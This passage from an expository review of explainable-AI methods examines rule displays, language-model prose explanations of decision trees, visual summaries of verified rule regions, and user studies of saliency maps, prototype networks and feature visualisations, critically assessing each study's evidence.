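RuleMatrix therefore gives readers more information than a list of the same rules. The extra information makes the rules easier to use and also shows how closely they match the network. For networks with two middle layers trained on diabetes data, the extracted rules agreed with the network on about 90 per cent of cases. Someone who reads only the rules cannot know this, or which rules are least faithful.

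Nine people tried the display. Six were graduate students in computer science, and three had worked on machine-learning research projects. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of free exploration, they answered questions about 20 rules with one to three conditions each. The rules imitated a diabetes network with two middle layers of 20 units. Participants had to identify which rule was most faithful to the network, under which rule the network was most likely to be wrong, and what the network would predict for a given patient.

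The participants gave 120 correct answers out of 126, or 95 per cent, and took just under 15 minutes on average. None of them used a plain list or table for comparison, so the study shows that they could learn to use the display, but not that it helped them more than text would have.

Participants did worst at choosing the written description that matched a rule in the display, with 16 correct answers out of 18. Both errors came from misreading an inequality in the answer options, such as taking "29 < x" for "x < 29". Three of the nine participants complained that the inequalities were easy to misread. Ming and colleagues conclude that text is less intuitive than graphics for showing ranges, although plain words such as "over 29" might also have prevented the errors. Another participant had trouble understanding that the conditions of a rule combine only with "and", which a sentence makes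 explicit but a row of boxes does not show on its own.

Ming and colleagues also used the display to improve a diabetes network. The aligned columns showed clearly that several rules classified younger patients as healthy, so they looked for errors among patients over 32. They narrowed the search to a group of 62 patients for whom the network was right only 56 per cent of the time. When they repeated 31 cases from this group in the training data, average accuracy on the test data rose from 72.4 to 75.5 per cent, a gain of about six patients out of 192. This is a plausible use for the display, but the people using it had designed it, and they did not check whether repeating other cases would have worked as well.

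### Prose written by a language model

*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rewriting rules as prose. The rules came from a decision tree, not a neural network, trained to classify computer network traffic as harmless or a threat. The tree was at most four levels deep and classified 98.7 per cent of the test cases correctly.

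In one version, a program filled in a template for each step through the tree. A typical sentence, from the paper's iris example, is that the petal width was greater than 0.8 cm, so the tree took the right-hand path. In the other version, the language model GPT-4 wrote an explanation in simple terms.

Ten people, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, read explanations of ten decisions, then answered counterfactual questions with "true", "false" or "unsure". In the iris example, one such question would be whether the outcome would change if the petal were only 0.5 cm wide. The average score was 12.4 out of 25 with the template and 17.3 with GPT-4's prose, 39.5 per cent higher.

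This is a large difference, but the study was small and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 5.6. The paper gives no significance test, and its combined average of 30.4 out of 50 does not match the sum of the two averages, 29.7. It also does not mention which version people saw first. If it was the template, some of the improvement may be due to practice.

More importantly, the two versions contained different information. Ziems and colleagues wanted the prose to add background knowledge, for instance that one species of iris tends to have longer and wider petals than the others. They also gave GPT-4 the whole tree as text, along with the proportion of each class at each step, while the template described only the path that led to the decision.

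Answers to counterfactual questions can depend on the rest of the tree. A different petal width may send a flower down another branch that still ends in the same class, and readers cannot tell from the path alone whether it does. The higher scores could therefore come from clearer sentences, useful background or extra facts about the tree. A study could separate these effects by giving GPT-4 only the path and forbidding it to add anything, or by adding the same background and the rest of the tree to the template.

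The quiz did not directly test whether the prose was true to the tree. Ziems and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it lets them measure understanding without writing model answers. If GPT-4 had stated a wrong threshold, readers would probably have lost points. But a wrong answer could be the fault of either the text or the reader, and a made-up reason why a measurement matters might not affect the score. Ziems and colleagues also note that the explanations get worse as the tree gets deeper.

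For a proven rule, one can test the prose more strictly. Someone who has seen only the prose writes down the rule it expresses. A solver then looks for an input that fits this reconstructed rule but not the original. If no such input exists, the prose keeps the guarantee. Call the original rule φ and the reconstructed one ψ. The test is whether

for every input x, if ψ(x) holds, then φ(x) holds.

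Swapping φ and ψ gives the reverse test, which checks whether the prose covers everything in the original. The prose and the original are informationally equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Putting the rule "if age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 300, the class is high risk" into prose can change which patients it covers. A version that mentions only patients over 65 with cholesterol over 300 is still correct but covers fewer people, while one that leaves out cholesterol covers more people, so the proof no longer applies. "Older patients with high cholesterol are at high risk" may well be the easiest version to read, but a solver can't check it because "older" and "high" have no stated thresholds.

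A solver cannot check an added explanation such as "because cholesterol narrows the arteries". That is a claim about medicine, and it can be true even if the network learned its rule from a coincidence in the data. It is safer to keep such background separate from the rule and to show the exact conditions next to the prose so readers can compare them.

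## Pictures of the region a rule covers

Tables and prose are less helpful for formulas whose inequalities mix many features, such as those for the heart-attack network. Leopardi and colleagues instead look at the geometry of the region that a formula covers. This region has 13 dimensions, so it cannot be drawn directly on a two-dimensional page.

### Slices and projections

A slice fixes all but two features at chosen values and shows which combinations of the remaining two satisfy the rule. A projection shows which combinations of two features satisfy the rule for at least one choice of values for the other features.

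The small classifier from earlier shows how much a slice and a projection can differ. Its full rule, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5, covers half of the unit cube. The input to explain is (1, 0.8, 0.2), and a slice at x₃ = 0.2 leaves the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3, a triangle of area 0.245. The projection uses x₃ = 1, the value that makes the rule easiest to satisfy, so the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5.

| Drawing | Condition on x₁ and x₂ | Area |
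|---|---|---|
| Slice at x₃ = 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Slice at x₃ = 0.2 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3 | 0.245 |
| Slice at x₃ = 0.9 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Projection | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 0.875 |

A projection loses the rule's guarantee, which a slice keeps as long as its caption lists the fixed values. For example, the point (0.3, 0.3) lies inside the projection but belongs to the region only when x₃ is at least 0.9. Someone who reads the projection as "these values guarantee the high class" would be wrong about this point for most values of x₃.

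The error grows with the number of collapsed features. Suppose the classifier had a fourth feature and the rule were x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2. This rule also covers half of all inputs, but its projection onto x₁ and x₂ fills the whole square, because x₃ and x₄ can add up to 2. In every example Labbaf and colleagues drew for the heart-attack network, the formulas from their most general setting also covered the entire projection, although they did not cover the whole feature space.

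They nevertheless consider projections more informative than simple slices, because a slice shows almost nothing about the features it fixes. They recommend slices for local detail and for comparison with the network's decision boundary, and projections for comparing how far different rules extend. Exact projections take a lot of computation, but linear programming can approximate them. The choice doesn't matter for abductive and interval explanations because their regions are boxes, so a slice and a projection show the same area, as Kolárik and colleagues point out in their survey.

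Projections can also hide a shape's structure, because points at its front and back land on top of each other. A hollow sphere therefore looks much like a solid one. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019) call projections opaque for this reason in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*. They also drew the regions that a classifier assigned to three groups of wines. With three features, slices showed that one group's boundary was a sphere, which a projection had hidden. With five features, the boundary between two groups looked almost straight in projection but was curved near the centre.

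Their slices have to be thick, because they contain data points and a thin slice would catch hardly any. To keep about the same share of points, the slice's half-thickness has to grow from 0.1 of the data's radius in three dimensions to 0.46 in five. By the same formula, it would be 0.81 in 13 dimensions, so the slice would span most of the data's width. A logical formula avoids this problem, since a computer can substitute exact values into it and draw an infinitely thin slice.

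A thin slice still depends on where it is cut. The slices in the table all come from the same rule, but they range from an eighth of the square to more than four fifths. *Hypersliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Möller and colleagues, 2018) draws slices through many sampled points on top of each other, with one panel for each pair of features. A viewer can select a single slice and see the matching slices in the other panels. This gives a better impression of the whole shape, but the heart-attack network has 13 features, which make 78 pairs, so each rule would need 78 panels. Torsney-Weir and colleagues evaluated the tool with three case studies and measurements of its running time.

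The blank part of a picture can also mislead. The space explanation x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 covers 0.125 of the slice at x₃ = 0.2, but the classifier gives the high class in 0.245 of it, so almost half of the high-class area stays blank. Labbaf and colleagues found that the size of this gap depends on how they compute the rule. They compared a rule computed for two chosen features with a slice through a rule computed for all 13, after removing every unnecessary condition from both. For the pairs of features they tabulated, the two-feature rule covered strictly more of the slice in 65 to 89 per cent of cases and never strictly less.

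One of Labbaf and colleagues' focused slices links a high risk of heart attack to increasing age and decreasing blood pressure. They present this as resembling a real-world relation, but a doctor might well object, since high blood pressure is a well-known risk factor. The network may have learned something odd, or the relation may hold only at this patient's values for the other 11 features. Such pictures could be useful because a doctor would be much less likely to notice that the relation is questionable from a formula with 51 terms.

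### The longest segment inside the region

Leopardi and colleagues propose three ways to summarise a region without looking at all its dimensions. The first is its maximum diameter, the longest straight segment that fits inside. They interpret this segment as a linear relation between features along which the class stays the same.

Their program picks a random point, moves it along one dimension to the surface of the region, does the same for a second point, and measures the distance between them. It repeats this many times and keeps the most distant pair. They apply the program only to formulas whose regions are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The guarantee therefore holds along the whole line. In a region made of separate pieces, the line could pass through inputs of another class.

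For one heart-attack explanation, the result was

0.3 ≤ X₁ ≤ 1 and X₅ = −0.096X₁ + 0.24,

where X₁ is age and X₅ is cholesterol, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Along this segment, age covers 70 per cent of its range while cholesterol falls by about 7 per cent of its own. In plain words, the network's answer stays the same for patients of very different ages if their cholesterol is fairly low and nearly constant. This is certainly easier to read than the original formula, and Leopardi and colleagues are right that it still comes with a guarantee, which a saliency map does not offer.

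However, the formula includes only two of the 13 features. It describes a segment in a two-dimensional slice, so the guarantee also depends on the fixed values of the other 11. A reader who forgets those values may predict the wrong class. For the small classifier, the longest segment in the slice at x₃ = 0.2 is "0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ = 1.3 − x₁". The features add up to exactly 1.5 everywhere on this segment, and the class is high. If x₃ is 0 instead, they add up to 1.3 and the class is low along the whole segment.

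In this slice, the segment runs along the classifier's boundary and correctly shows that x₁ and x₂ can make up for each other. The full region is less cooperative. It has six longest segments, each 1.5 long, and two of them are:

- from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0.5, 1), where x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ and x₃ = 1 − x₁
- from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0.5), where x₂ = 1 − x₁ and x₃ = 0.5 + 0.5x₁

On the first segment, x₂ rises with x₁, and on the second it falls. The classifier adds up the features and treats them all alike, so the relation a program reports depends on which segment it finds. None of the six passes through (1, 0.8, 0.2), the input the rule was supposed to explain.

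A segment can even suggest a relation between features where the rule has none. With two features, an interval explanation covers a rectangle, and the longest segments in it are the two diagonals. These are equally long, but one suggests that the features rise together and the other suggests that one feature falls as the other rises.

Leopardi and colleagues discard the relation when a region is close to a sphere, because the direction of the longest segment then means little. They measure the region's length in many directions and reject the relation if the variance is below 2 per cent. Four of the explanations they illustrate failed this check. But a rectangle with sides of 1 and 0.5 has two equally long diagonals that point in different directions, and it would still pass if the lengths were measured through its centre, as their variance is about 5 per cent. A better check would look for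 other segments nearly as long as the longest one and report whether they point the same way.

The search may also miss the longest segment. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (2013) notes that finding this segment in a region defined by linear inequalities is NP-hard for ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Random search works well in two dimensions but not in 13. In a 13-dimensional unit cube, two random points are typically about 1.5 apart, while the longest diagonal is 3.6. Moving each point to the surface along one coordinate adds little to the distance between them.

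Rescaling an input, such as doubling the range of cholesterol, can also change which segment is longest, even though the network and the rule stay the same. The ends of the segment lie on the surface of the region, so rounding their coordinates for readers can push them outside it. A program could avoid this by shortening the segment slightly before rounding, then checking the rounded segment with a solver.

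Even a correct segment covers almost no patients. It covers a patient halfway along the age range only if their cholesterol is exactly 0.192 on the rescaled axis. Like an abductive explanation, the segment has a volume of 0. It shows one direction in which patients can differ without changing the class, but not how far they can move away from the line.

### The point nearest the origin

For images, Leopardi and colleagues use the minimum norm point, the point in the region closest to the origin. In their digit images, the background is black and black pixels have the value 0, so this point is the darkest image the rule still covers, measured by Euclidean distance from an all-black image. They find it with a standard optimisation method.

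They computed these images for rules of two strengths. The bright pixels were sparse and fuzzy with the more general "weak" setting and dense with the narrower "strong" setting, so Leopardi and colleagues suggest that strong rules are more suitable. In their survey, Kolárik and colleagues also recommend stronger settings for images because the pictures are smoother and easier to interpret.

The smoother picture may look better because its rule covers a smaller region. The small classifier has a strong rule, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, and a weak one, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. The point nearest the origin is (0.9, 0.9, 0) for the strong rule and (0.75, 0.75, 0) for the weak one. The strong rule's point is closer to the original input, (1, 0.8, 0.2). In the extreme, a rule that fixes every pixel covers only the original image, so its picture is a perfect digit from which readers learn nothing about the network.

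The picture does not always identify the pixels that need to be brighter than 0, although Leopardi and colleagues state that it does. For the full rule, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.5, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where all three features are equally bright. But (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) also satisfy the rule, so no single feature has to be above 0. A program could find the pixels that the rule requires by minimising each pixel's brightness separately over the region and keeping those whose minimum is above 0. This takes 784 small optimisation problems for a digit. Even then, a pixel could be necessary for the rule but not for the network, since images outside the region can have the same class.

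Black pixels are safer to interpret only in that they clearly do not have to be bright to satisfy the rule. They may still have to stay dark, and the picture does not show which black pixels must stay dark and which make no difference. For the rule x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5, the nearest point is (0.5, 0), so the second feature appears black, but raising it to 0.6 always breaks the rule. The dark pixels beside Wu and colleagues' handwritten "2" also had to stay dark.

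Later papers by the group interpret the picture differently. The survey treats how much darker a pixel is than in the original as a sign of how much freedom the rule gives it. In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues described the picture as showing how much each pixel can be darkened while the class stays guaranteed, and used it to compare methods. On this reading, a picture with more darkened pixels belongs to a more general rule, so a result that earlier counted against the weak setting is now evidence of generality.

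The new reading also has a problem, because the picture shows changes that are made together. Moving from the original (1, 0.8, 0.2) to the nearest point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) darkens the first two features and brightens the third. If a reader darkens the first two to 0.5 but leaves the third at 0.2, the features add up to 1.2 and the class is low. The picture also gives the wrong limits for changing one feature at a time. If the other features keep their original values, x₂ can fall to 0.3 and x₃ to 0, but the picture suggests that x₂ can fall only to 0.5 and x₃ cannot fall at all.

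Kolárik and colleagues compared pictures for a 0, a 4 and a 5. With their own method, many pixels became darker. With VeriX, only a few isolated pixels turned black, even without a limit on how much pixels could change. They conclude that their explanations are substantially more general. This may be true, but the test favours rules that let pixels become darker. Most of a digit image is already black and can only become brighter, which the test does not count.

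Leopardi and colleagues stress that a minimum norm point is itself a logical explanation, unlike a saliency map. But a single point guarantees only its own class, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the image. Any correctly classified photograph of a 6 is an explanation in this sense. They do not mention a more useful guarantee. The region is convex and contains the original digit, so every blend between the original and the darkened image also keeps the class. An animation that fades from one to the other would show these blends.

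*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixels are not the right units for explanations meant for people. It combines formal guarantees with networks that explain a decision with typical examples.

### The share of all inputs

The third summary is the share of all possible inputs that satisfy the rule, which the program estimates by random sampling. Unlike the longest segment, this share does not depend on the units of the features, because rescaling a feature stretches the region and the whole input space by the same factor. People can also use it to compare rules that explain different patients and do not overlap.

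The precision depends on the number of hits. If a rule covers a share p of the space and the program draws n points, the expected number of hits is np, and for small p the typical relative error is about 1/√(np).

| Setting | Average share | Expected hits in 100,000 draws | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0000077 | 0.8 | over 100% |
| Mid | 0.000344 | 34 | 17% |
| Weak | 0.0035 | 350 | 5% |

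For the mid setting, Leopardi and colleagues report an error of 15 per cent with 100,000 points (3.6 seconds), 7 per cent with a million (10.2 seconds) and 1 per cent with ten million (97.3 seconds). These figures fit the formula well. They say the numbers are similar for the other settings, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, since 100,000 draws at the strong setting would usually produce one hit or none. Many of the strong rules also fix a feature at one value, which makes their volume exactly 0. For such rules, the survey suggests counting the fixed features and measuring the volume only over the rest.

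The same method shows how far two-dimensional pictures exaggerate the size of a region. Leopardi and colleagues measured how much of each slice the explanations covered, for every pair of heart-attack features. Mid explanations covered 34 per cent of the average slice but only 0.034 per cent of the full space, a thousandth as much. Weak explanations covered 49 per cent of the average slice and 0.35 per cent of the full space. The shares can differ this much because modest limits on each of 13 features together exclude most of the space. Someone who sees half the plane coloured in is unlikely to guess how little of the full space the region covers, so the caption should give that figure.

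For a doctor, though, the share of patients a rule covers is more informative than the share of possible inputs. Random inputs include combinations of measurements that no living person has, so a rule that covers 0.35 per cent of the input space might cover a third of real patients or none. Counting how many of the 303 patients in the dataset fit the rule would be quick, and the result would be easier to interpret. Readers may ignore either number, as people ignored coverage when Fürnkranz and colleagues asked them to compare rules about films.

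### Whether people understand the pictures

Leopardi and colleagues write that their methods make logical explanations useful to experts such as physicians, who do not need to know logic. They report no test with physicians or anyone else, so this is a hypothesis, though a reasonable one, since a line through a plot of age and cholesterol is much easier to understand than 51 inequalities. But the mistakes described above are easy to make, and a picture that seems clear could lead people to make them confidently.

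Later work by the group has not tested the claim either. The survey describes the paper as "demonstrating the usability of the explanations for domain experts", although no expert took part. In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues reported that their formulas could take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. They argued that this did not hinder interpretability, because a computer needs only a few seconds to find the minimum norm point. The computing time is evidence of how quickly the picture can be made, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands it.

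*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a thesis, describes a pilot experiment in which people judged whether two images showed the same four-dimensional object or its mirror image. They did little better than chance when the objects and viewpoints kept changing and they received no feedback. They improved with feedback, and were almost always right when the same object appeared throughout. A doctor who reads rules for one patient after another is closer to the first situation, because each patient's rule covers its own region. Recognising mirror images is a different task from reading a rule, so the result mainly suggests that training and repeated use of the same region could matter.

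An experiment on the claim itself could use the heart-attack network and medical students, divided at random into five groups. All would see a patient's measurements and the network's answer. One group would see nothing else. The others would also see one of these:

- the shortest proven formula that a solver can find
- a slice with the fixed values in its caption
- the longest segment, drawn and put into words
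- a random segment of similar length from the same region

Comparing the random segment with the longest one would show whether the choice of segment matters. Students would judge new patients as "guaranteed high risk", "guaranteed low risk" or "no guarantee". Some patients should differ from the original only in a feature that the picture leaves out, to identify students who forget that the feature's value is fixed. Students would also do a validation task in which half the rules contain planted faults. The main measures would be accuracy and how often students see a guarantee that does not exist, with confidence recorded separately.

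If individual scores vary as much as they did in the first robot experiment, where the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take about 63 people per group, or 315 across all groups. In a similar test for the digit pictures, participants could identify which pixels they can blacken without losing the guarantee, with one group seeing the minimum norm image and another seeing only the original digit. If the pictures work as intended, people who see them should do better at these tasks without claiming more guarantees than the rule provides.

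## Whether saliency maps and other visual explanations are understood

Leopardi and colleagues contrast their pictures of regions with saliency maps, which colour in the important parts of a photograph but offer no logical guarantee. People might still prefer saliency maps if they are easier to understand, and they look self-explanatory. Since 2020, researchers have tested visual explanations on thousands of people, with mixed results.

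### How the pictures are made

The simplest saliency map colours each pixel according to how much a small change in it would change the network's score for a class. For an input x and a score S, the value at pixel i is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several variations, including these:

- Gradient times input is xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.
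- Integrated gradients is (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x, where b is a baseline such as a black image.

Integrated gradients helps when a score levels off. Suppose the score is S = min(1, x) and x is 3. A small change in x doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0, although lowering x to 0 would remove the whole score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by 3, the change in x, gives 1, the full score.

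For the small classifier from earlier, the score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The gradient is 1 for every feature, whatever the input, so the map colours all three alike. For the input (1, 0.8, 0.2), both variations give 1, 0.8 and 0.2 if the baseline is 0. In images, black pixels have the value 0, so multiplying by the input always leaves them blank. Such a map would not show the dark pixels beside Wu and colleagues' handwritten "2", even though they had to stay dark to keep the class.

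Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In an image classifier, this layer consists of channels, each of which is a coarse grid of numbers that measure how strongly some pattern is present at each position. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, give the formula for explaining a single unit. With a class score S in place of the unit's output, it becomes

γₖ = average over all positions u of ∂S/∂Aₖ(u)

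H(u) = max(0, γ₁A₁(u) + γ₂A₂(u) + …),

where Aₖ(u) is the value of channel k at position u, and H(u) is the brightness of the map there. Suppose one channel responds to snow and has a weight γ of 2, and another responds to fur and has a weight of −1. Where snow is 3 and fur is 1, the map's value is 5. Where snow is 0 and fur is 2, the sum is −2, so the map is blank. Evidence against the class therefore disappears. The map is also coarse. In one of the networks that Geng and colleagues studied, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

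A map also depends on the question it is meant to answer. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) use a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, as an example. A map for "why spoonbill?" colours the head and body, while one for "why spoonbill and not flamingo?" colours the neck, which is S-shaped in flamingos. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers still disagree about which kind of question saliency maps are meant to answer.

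Activation maximisation produces optimised images, which show what activates a unit but not why the network assigned a photograph to its class. To increase the unit's activation a, the program starts with an image x of random noise and repeatedly replaces x with x + η × ∂a/∂x, where η is a small number. According to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), this basic method produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that make the pictures look more natural. The final image therefore depends on the constraints as well as the unit.

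Prototype methods compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet learns ten small image patches for each of 200 bird species. It finds the region of a new photograph most similar to each patch and gives the match a similarity score s. The score for a species is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + … + w₁₀s₁₀, and ProtoPNet predicts the species with the highest score. ProtoTree puts patches in a decision tree and, at each of up to ten steps, checks whether the photograph contains something similar enough to one patch.

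### Saliency maps alongside a prediction

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some saw only the photograph, some also saw a neural network's prediction, and some saw the photograph, the prediction and a saliency map made with integrated gradients.

All the predictions came from the same network, but the maps varied in quality. The good maps came from that network and mainly coloured lines on the face and the area around the eyes. The misleading maps came from another network, which was trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so they often coloured the background. The random maps did not come from any network and coloured spots near the edge of the photograph.

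| What people saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat the AI" | 8.0 |

The predictions helped, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, which reveals nothing about how it works, led to the same average error as showing the good maps. The trial had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, but it could easily have missed a gain of 0.4 years, the apparent benefit of the good maps.

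Bad maps did not significantly reduce people's trust either, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions. This result is less certain, because the margin of error includes a fairly large loss of trust with random maps. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, people gave the good maps an average of 5.4 out of 7 and the random maps 4.7, although the random maps did not colour the face.

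A short written guide seems to have worked better than the maps. One group saw no predictions but learned beforehand that the most important regions were the area around the eyes and lines on the face, followed by the mouth and nose. The researchers wrote this guide after examining 200 maps by hand. It reduced the average error by 1.2 years, while maps without predictions had only small, non-significant effects. The group with the guide also saw a grid of example maps, and may have learned more about judging ages than about the network. Still, the result suggests that people may get more from a general statement than from a separate picture of each case.

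Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Besides the two prototype methods, they tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of a photograph. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

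| Method | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked correct class when network was right | Picked correct class when network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When they had to pick one of four classes using Grad-CAM, they did well if the network was right. If it was wrong, which is when people most need to notice a problem, they did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

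Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But they had no group without explanations, so the study cannot show that the explanations caused the high acceptance. People who cannot tell species apart may tend to believe a computer even without an explanation.

### True pictures that people misread

The BagNet results are especially useful because BagNet's maps accurately reflect, by design, how it chooses a class. BagNet makes one map for each class, adds up the values in each, and chooses the class with the highest total. To find out which of four classes BagNet had chosen, people only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded 50 per cent of the time when BagNet was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes probably looked too similar to compare by eye. Printing each map's total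 next to it would have made the answer obvious.

People had a different problem with ProtoTree, whose explanations have the same form as a set of rules, one for each path through the tree. Kim and colleagues tested people's understanding of decision trees with a simple example, and 86.5 per cent of the answers were correct. But when the same people judged ProtoTree's predictions, they did not do significantly better than guessing.

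Participants could follow ProtoTree's logic but could not judge its conditions, each of which depended on whether a region looked like a certain patch. Their similarity ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either. The full tree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so Kim and colleagues simplified the task and had participants make only the last two decisions.

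People in the HIVE studies thought they understood the methods fairly well, rating their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning how they had done. Even though the explanations had often failed to help them, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it was, on average, 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the situation was.

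### What excites a unit

Borowski and colleagues tested whether optimised images help people predict how part of a network responds. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly excited the channel, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and beginners.

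Optimised images might still be better at isolating what causes a response. Photographs of dogs usually contain both eyes and faces, so someone who sees only photographs cannot tell which of the two matters. To test whether optimised images help, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, showed people two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which would excite the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants.

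Optimised images helped people slightly, but not clearly more than simpler pictures did. People who saw optimised images were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs with all but one patch blurred. People who saw no examples were still right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they could reasonably guess that the main object matters.

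Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had more than 1,900 people repeat the task of choosing between two photographs, this time for 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network, and people who saw photographs answered about 80 per cent correctly. Newer networks and networks trained on far more images were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a design almost ten years old.

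The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses. When they chose slightly less extreme ones for two of the networks, accuracy with photographs dropped sharply and accuracy with optimised images fell close to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most but not how it behaves on more ordinary images, and someone who understands a rule only through its most typical cases has the same weakness.

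### Pictures that are untrue to the network

A saliency map that has little to do with what the network has learned will mislead even a careful reader. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this problem. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised them. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

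Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps that combine this method with Grad-CAM. Both kinds closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a neural network. Someone who saw an outlined bird might think the network had found the bird, when the outline came mostly from the photograph.

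Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to classify. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the last layers, the positive and negative values on the maps were scrambled almost at once, but the bird's shape remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so some of the photograph always remains visible in the map. A statistical comparison detected the change, but a person could easily have missed it.

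Later work suggests that these tests are not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the reply's own tests, in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. This meant the correct map was known in advance, which it isn't for ordinary photographs.

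Researchers often measure indirectly how faithful a saliency map is to the network, by deleting the pixels that the map ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, note that the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, and that the measure favours explanation methods that use the same replacement internally.

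Another limit of deletion is that it can show that a region matters without showing that other regions don't. Geng and colleagues used Grad-CAM and a related method to find regions that keep a unit above its threshold, and accepted a region if blurring it pushed the unit below. For ResNet-50, this worked in 90 per cent of cases, but blurring randomly placed rectangles of about the same size worked in 81 per cent. The accepted regions typically covered almost half the photograph, so blurring nearly any large area may be enough.

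Zimmermann and colleagues cite 2023 work by Geirhos and others, which showed that optimised images can be misleading. These images look very different from photographs, so a unit may respond to them for reasons that play no part in its response to photographs. Someone could therefore describe an optimised image accurately and still misunderstand the network.

### Tasks where saliency maps help

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from Colin and colleagues, who tested whether 1,150 people could learn to predict a network's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw a saliency map with each image they studied. Nobody saw maps during the test, when a map could have given away the answer without teaching anything about the network. The researchers divided each group's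 accuracy by that of people who had seen no maps and called the result utility, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

In the first task, the network had to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34. By the last session, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 63 per cent for people who had seen no maps. Two other methods also helped significantly.

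In the second task, the network distinguished two families of leaves that look very similar to a beginner. Three methods helped significantly, with utilities of 1.11 to 1.13. Grad-CAM was not one of them, so the best method depends on the task.

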